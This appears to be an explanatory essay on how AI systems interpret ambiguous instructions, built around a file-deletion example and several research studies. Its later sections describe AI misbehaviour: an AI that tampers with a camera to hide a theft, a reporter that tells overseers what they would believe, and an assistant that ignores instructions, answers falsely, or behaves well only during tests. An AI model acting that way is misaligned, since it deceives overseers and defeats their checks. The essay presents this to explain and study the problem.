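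Definitions helped less in real contracts. In one contract, "Trademarks" meant only the names listed in an exhibit, and the distributor had to report unauthorised use of the Trademarks. When asked whether the distributor had to report a confusingly similar name that was not on the list, GPT-5.6 Terra answered correctly only when it was given the definition. Across 1,500 contract questions, definitions corrected 163 of its 320 mistakes but also turned 83 correct answers into wrong ones, so the total fell by only a quarter, to 240. Some definitions depend on other parts of the contract, such as an exhibit that somebody has removed.

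Some of these apparent mistakes may be errors in the answer key, because language models drafted most of the questions and their answers. Two models checked 20 questions from each set against the sources. Both supported the key for 18 of the questions about invented vocabularies but only 13 of the contract questions, so the results for the invented vocabularies are more reliable. One of the researchers also reviewed 27 questions, most of which the checking models had disagreed about, and judged 14 invalid or unsupported.

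A good definition can't help if the model never receives it. Many systems search a long document and give the model only a few passages. In the researchers' tests on contracts, those passages included the relevant definition only 29% to 44% of the time. Leila would do better to paste the definition from the records policy into her instruction than to ask whether the assistant knows what "temporary" means.

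### One specification, several behaviours

Companies that develop AI face a larger version of Leila's problem. Some write a specification, which describes how a system is meant to behave, and train their models to follow it. Two studies from 2025 tested how far such a specification determines what models do.

In *Stress-Testing Model Specs Reveals Character Differences among Language Models*, Zhang, Sleight and colleagues (2025) generated hundreds of thousands of requests that bring two values into conflict. In one, somebody about to meet a company's board asks for a paragraph promising, without caveats, that moving to the cloud will halve the company's IT costs. The researchers gave such requests to five OpenAI models. Three models from different companies then judged by majority vote whether each reply complied with OpenAI's published specification.

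| Replies that complied | Random sample of requests | Requests on which the five models differed strongly |
|---|---|---|
| All five | 76.1% | 17.9% |
| Some | 22.8% | 77.0% |
| None | 1.1% | 5.1% |

The table shows that the five models behaved differently despite being trained on the same text. The researchers designed the requests to be difficult, so the results don't measure how often models break the specification in ordinary use.

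Even when all five replies complied, they could be quite different. For example, one person asked how to build tools for self-defence. All the models declined to explain how to make a gun from household items, but some suggested other ways to stay safe and others only refused. The judges accepted all of these replies, so compliance with the specification does not show that two models interpret it the same way.

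The judges often disagreed too. Across 5,000 replies, pairs of judges agreed between 68% and 77% of the time. Given how often each judge found a problem, chance alone would produce 51% to 54% agreement. Fleiss' kappa, which measures agreement beyond chance among more than two judges, was 0.42.

In one case, a parent asked for a home-school science curriculum without evolution or climate change, and the model provided one. OpenAI's o3 found no false statements in the reply and judged that it complied with the specification. Claude 4 Sonnet judged that leaving out well-established theories conflicted with the specification's requirement for factual accuracy. Both had the same specification and the same reply, but they differed over whether an omission can be inaccurate. Zhang and colleagues checked the disagreements and concluded that most came from such differences of interpretation, not from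 oversights.

#### Rules about how to read rules

Lawyers have long had to apply general rules to cases that nobody foresaw, and *Statutory Construction and Interpretation for Artificial Intelligence* (He, Nadeem and colleagues, 2025) borrows some of their methods. It begins with an example in which GPT-4 controls a lift under Isaac Asimov's Three Laws of Robotics. The First Law forbids a robot to let a human being come to harm through inaction. When a couple asks to go to the lobby during a virus outbreak, GPT-4 reads this law very broadly and decides to lock them in the lift for their own safety.

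The researchers adapted 56 rules from the principles that Anthropic had published for its Claude models, and asked five other models whether replies in real conversations followed them. For 20 of the rules, at least one model disagreed with the others in more than half of the conversations. This could happen even if each model usually agreed with the majority. If five judges each independently gave the less common answer 13% of the time, they would be unanimous only about half the time (0.87⁵ ≈ 0.50). But the models disagreed in over 85% of conversations about the rule that a reply must "indicate a desire solely for humanity's benefit", which is hard to apply to a reply such as a soup recipe.

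Courts have conventions for reading statutes, such as keeping closely to the words or giving more weight to the purpose. He and colleagues gave the models one of 12 such conventions at a time. They measured disagreement by entropy. If P(y) is the share of judges who give verdict y, the entropy is

D = −Σ P(y) log₂ P(y), summed over the possible verdicts

With two possible verdicts, disagreement is 0 if all the judges agree and 1 if they are evenly split. For the five rules tested, disagreement was at or near its highest when the models had no convention to follow. Which conventions helped depended on the rule.

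The researchers also tried rewording rules so that a single model, judging replies under each of the 12 conventions, would reach the same verdict under all of them. One rule required a reply to "discourage and oppose" torture, slavery and cruelty. When they changed this to "not promote or condone", average entropy fell from 0.265 to 0.027.

The new rule is easier to apply partly because it requires less. The soup recipe clearly satisfies it, but whether it satisfies the original depends on how strictly one reads "oppose". Most people the researchers asked saw no substantial change in meaning. But for a developer who wanted models to speak out against cruelty, the new rule would be clearer and also wrong. As He and colleagues acknowledge, consistent verdicts do not guarantee that a rule captures what its author intended. Leila could get nearly perfect agreement by replacing "temporary files"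 with "files ending in .tmp", but she would still lose "recovered.tmp".

### Whether models ask

A careful human assistant who came across "recovered.tmp" might ask Leila about it before deleting anything. *Navigating Rifts in Human-LLM Grounding* (Shaikh, Mozannar and colleagues, 2025) reports that, in records of real conversations, language models asked for or offered clarification in 2% of their turns, while the people using them did so in 6%.

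In a comparison set of conversations where a person played the assistant, that person also clarified in only 2% of turns, so the difference does not show that models clarify less than people would in the same role. But people corrected a misunderstanding in 18% of their turns with models, compared with 3% with human assistants. The researchers warn against comparing these datasets too directly, because the tasks differed. Human assistants also asked a larger share of the follow-up questions, which seek more information rather than clear up an ambiguity. Users asked 1.7 times as many of these as human assistants did, but about 16 times as many as models did. The human assistants' questions may have prevented some misunderstandings.

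The researchers judged that 45% of the models' turns contained more than the person had reasonably requested, compared with 5% of human assistants' turns. A long answer that covers several interpretations can replace a clarifying question, since the reader can pick out the relevant part. This works for an explanation of tailbone pain but not for deleting files, because the assistant can't delete "recovered.tmp" under one interpretation and keep it under another.

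Models also acknowledged requests more often than people did, by saying things like "I understand" or repeating part of the request. Shaikh and colleagues think this gives people a false sense that the model has understood them. Such responses are weak evidence of understanding even in ordinary conversation, and weaker still from a system that produces them routinely.

The researchers then collected 1,740 requests to test whether models ask questions when they should. Some requests were too vague to answer well, such as a piece of code with no instructions, and others needed no question. The models, from 2024 and early 2025, responded correctly to 96% of the requests that needed no question and to about 2% of the vague ones. Some of the classifications are debatable. For example, "What causes tailbone pain?" is classed as needing clarification, though many people would prefer an answer. Newer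 models may also ask more often. Still, anyone who lets an assistant delete things would be unwise to assume that an instruction was clear because the assistant asked no questions.

### Choosing cases that separate the readings

If an assistant doesn't ask the right question unprompted, software can choose one. This is useful to programmers because an AI system can quickly write a program that looks right but doesn't do what they meant. *Intent Formalization* (Lahiri, 2026) gives the example of a request to remove duplicates from a list of numbers. For the list 1, 2, 3, 2, 4, this might mean keeping one copy of each number, which gives 1, 2, 3, 4. It might also mean removing every number that occurs more than once, which gives 1, 3, 4.

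*Interactive Code Generation via Test-Driven User-Intent Formalization* (2022) introduced a method, later called TiCoder, that lets the user clarify an instruction before seeing any code. A language model writes several candidate programs and several tests, each pairing an input with a proposed output. The user accepts or rejects a test, and the software discards the programs that conflict with the answer.

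The order of the tests matters, because people will only answer a few. Fakhoury, Naik and colleagues (2024), in *LLM-based Test-driven Interactive Code Generation*, describe a way to choose. If G⁺ is the set of remaining programs that pass a test and G⁻ is the set that fail it, the test's score is

score = min(|G⁺|, |G⁻|) / max(|G⁺|, |G⁻|)

The user sees the test with the highest score first. Suppose the assistant has written ten programs for deleting Leila's temporary files. All ten would delete a leftover file called "cache.tmp", so a test about that file scores 0. Six would delete "recovered.tmp" and four would keep it, so a test about that file scores 4/6, or about 0.67. Either answer from Leila will eliminate at least four programs. A random sample of files would give a better estimate of how often two programs differ, but Leila might have to answer many questions before reaching a file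 that the programs treat differently.

In a study with 15 professional programmers, participants correctly judged whether AI-written code did what it should 84% of the time with TiCoder and 40% of the time without it. Fakhoury and colleagues also ran a larger simulation on standard programming problems. Within five questions, the share of problems for which the top-ranked program was correct rose by about 46 percentage points on average. But the simulated user knew the correct solution and never made a mistake. A real user might misread a test and reject it, and the software would then discard the right program.

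The method can also only distinguish interpretations that appear among the candidate programs. If all ten programs would delete "recovered.tmp", the test scores 0 and Leila may never see it. This could easily happen, because models tend to repeat their mistakes about familiar words.

#### From tests to formal specifications

A few tests leave most inputs unchecked. Lahiri proposes that AI systems also translate requests into formal specifications that a computer can check, a task he calls intent formalisation. With a suitable specification, software can sometimes prove that a program behaves correctly on every input.

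The specification may still be wrong. In one of Lahiri's examples, GPT-4 wrote a specification for finding the elements that two lists have in common. It required every element of the result to appear in both lists, and allowed no repeats. Expert reviewers had rated it strong, but a program that always returned an empty list would satisfy it. The specification should have required an element to be in the result *if and only if* it appears in both lists. Similarly, if Leila's specification required only that every deleted file be temporary, an assistant could meet it by deleting nothing.

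An automated check found the mistake by changing examples of correct results into incorrect ones and seeing whether the specification rejected them. Such a check has a limited number of counterexamples, and somebody has to provide the correct results. Lahiri says that only the user can finally judge whether a specification is right, because the user's intention is not written down anywhere else. A proof can guarantee that a program deletes exactly the files that meet the formal definition of "temporary", but not that Leila means the same thing by the word.

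### When two readings pass every test

All these methods assume that people can tell whether a system handled a case correctly. *Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021) gives an example in which they can't. An AI system protects a diamond in a vault. It predicts what the security camera will show after various sequences of actions, and chooses a sequence whose predicted video people like. Some actions are too complicated for people to follow. A sequence might let a thief take the diamond but tamper with the camera so that the diamond still appears to be there.

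The system must have information about the tampering, because it could not otherwise predict the video correctly. The developers could ask it whether the diamond is still there. They could train a component called a reporter to answer such questions, using cases simple enough for people to be certain of the answers.

Two very different reporters would pass this training. Let s be the system's internal information about a case, and v(s) the part that people can see, namely the actions and the video. A "direct translator" uses s to work out where the diamond is and gives the answer T(s). A "human simulator" works out what a person would conclude from what they can see, and gives the answer H(v(s)). In every case that people can judge correctly,

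T(s) = H(v(s))

If the system has hidden a theft well enough, the direct translator answers "no" when asked whether the diamond is there, while the human simulator answers "yes", as a person watching the video would. In effect, the direct translator uses "the diamond is there" literally, but the human simulator uses it to mean that a person would think the diamond is there.

This resembles Tom's strange use of "green", but Ines could expose that by waiting until the year after next. With a well-hidden theft, people can't identify the correct answer even when the case arises. Adding more test cases that people can judge will not help, because the (1 − e)ⁿ calculation applies only to cases from the same source as the sample. Human mistakes make the problem worse by leading training to favour the human simulator. If people wrongly label a training video, the simulator will match the wrong label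 and the direct translator will not.

The argument shows that a reporter could pass every available test and still mislead people, but Christiano and colleagues say it is unclear whether training would produce such a reporter. They look for possible failures because they want a method that works even in the worst case.

Some proposed solutions are meant to make the simulator harder to learn. The direct translator's answers depend on details of the system's internal information that the simulator ignores, so developers might reward reporters whose answers vary with those details. But the Alignment Research Center's *ELK prize results* points out that a reporter could use the same details as random numbers to choose among answers a person would find plausible, so that its answers would vary without becoming more truthful.

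People can also examine the system directly, as Carnap suggested doing with a robot's blueprint. *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from "Quirky" Language Models* (2023) looks for patterns in a model's internal activity that indicate the truth even when its answers are misleading. Such patterns give people evidence besides the answers, but they still have to find out whether a pattern tracks what is true or what a person would believe.

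Leila could face a modest version of the problem if she judges the assistant by whether she later misses any files. She couldn't tell an assistant that deletes only files she doesn't need from one that deletes only files she won't notice are gone. To find out which she has, she would have to compare the deletions with a backup.

### Misunderstanding, disregard and inability

Suppose Leila tells the assistant to delete only temporary files, and it deletes "recovered.tmp", which she doesn't count as temporary. It may have misunderstood her and classified the file as temporary. It may instead have classified the file correctly but disregarded the instruction, perhaps because its training rewarded freeing disk space more than following instructions. Or it may have been unable to carry out the instruction properly, for example because it wrote a command that matched too many files. The deletion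 alone doesn't show which explanation is correct.

The explanation matters because each problem needs a different solution. A clearer definition of "temporary" may correct a misunderstanding, but it won't fix a faulty command or change what training has rewarded.

Leila could also ask in a new conversation whether "recovered.tmp" is a temporary file. If the assistant says "yes", misunderstanding is the most likely explanation. If it says "no", she could restore the file and give the assistant a simpler tool that deletes one file at a time. If the assistant then keeps the file, the original command was probably at fault. She could also vary how much space she asks it to free. If the assistant deletes the file only when it can't reach the target otherwise, it becomes more likely that it understood the instruction but disregarded it.

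None of these tests is conclusive. An assistant that disregards an instruction might also give a false answer about the file. A model may also classify a file correctly when asked but fail to use that classification when it acts, as in potemkin understanding. We could call this either misunderstanding or inability, and it isn't clear that anything would settle which. Tests of specifications are also inconclusive. When all five OpenAI models failed to comply, Zhang and colleagues often found that the specification contradicted itself or was unclear. But we can't infer this from the number of failures alone, because models that understood a clear rule would also fail if their training had given them a stronger tendency to do something else.

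An assistant that passes a test may still behave differently when it acts for real. Leila's test folder might be tidier than her real one, or Owen might save new files on the shared drive after the dry run. Language models can also respond differently to the same request.

The test may also change what the assistant does. "List the files you would delete" is a different instruction from "delete the files", and training may have rewarded careful lists for the first and quick results for the second. The assistant could then produce a perfect list and delete something else, without any plan to deceive the user. A dry run is also easy to recognise, so a system that can recognise tests could behave well only during them.

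Leila can reduce this risk by making the test more like real use. She could give the assistant a full copy of her folder and the real instruction, let it delete files from the copy and inspect the result. When she lets it work on the original, she can compare what it deletes with the list she approved. If the two differ, she can restore the files from the recycle bin, as long as she has checked that the assistant uses "delete" to mean moving files there and not erasing them permanently.
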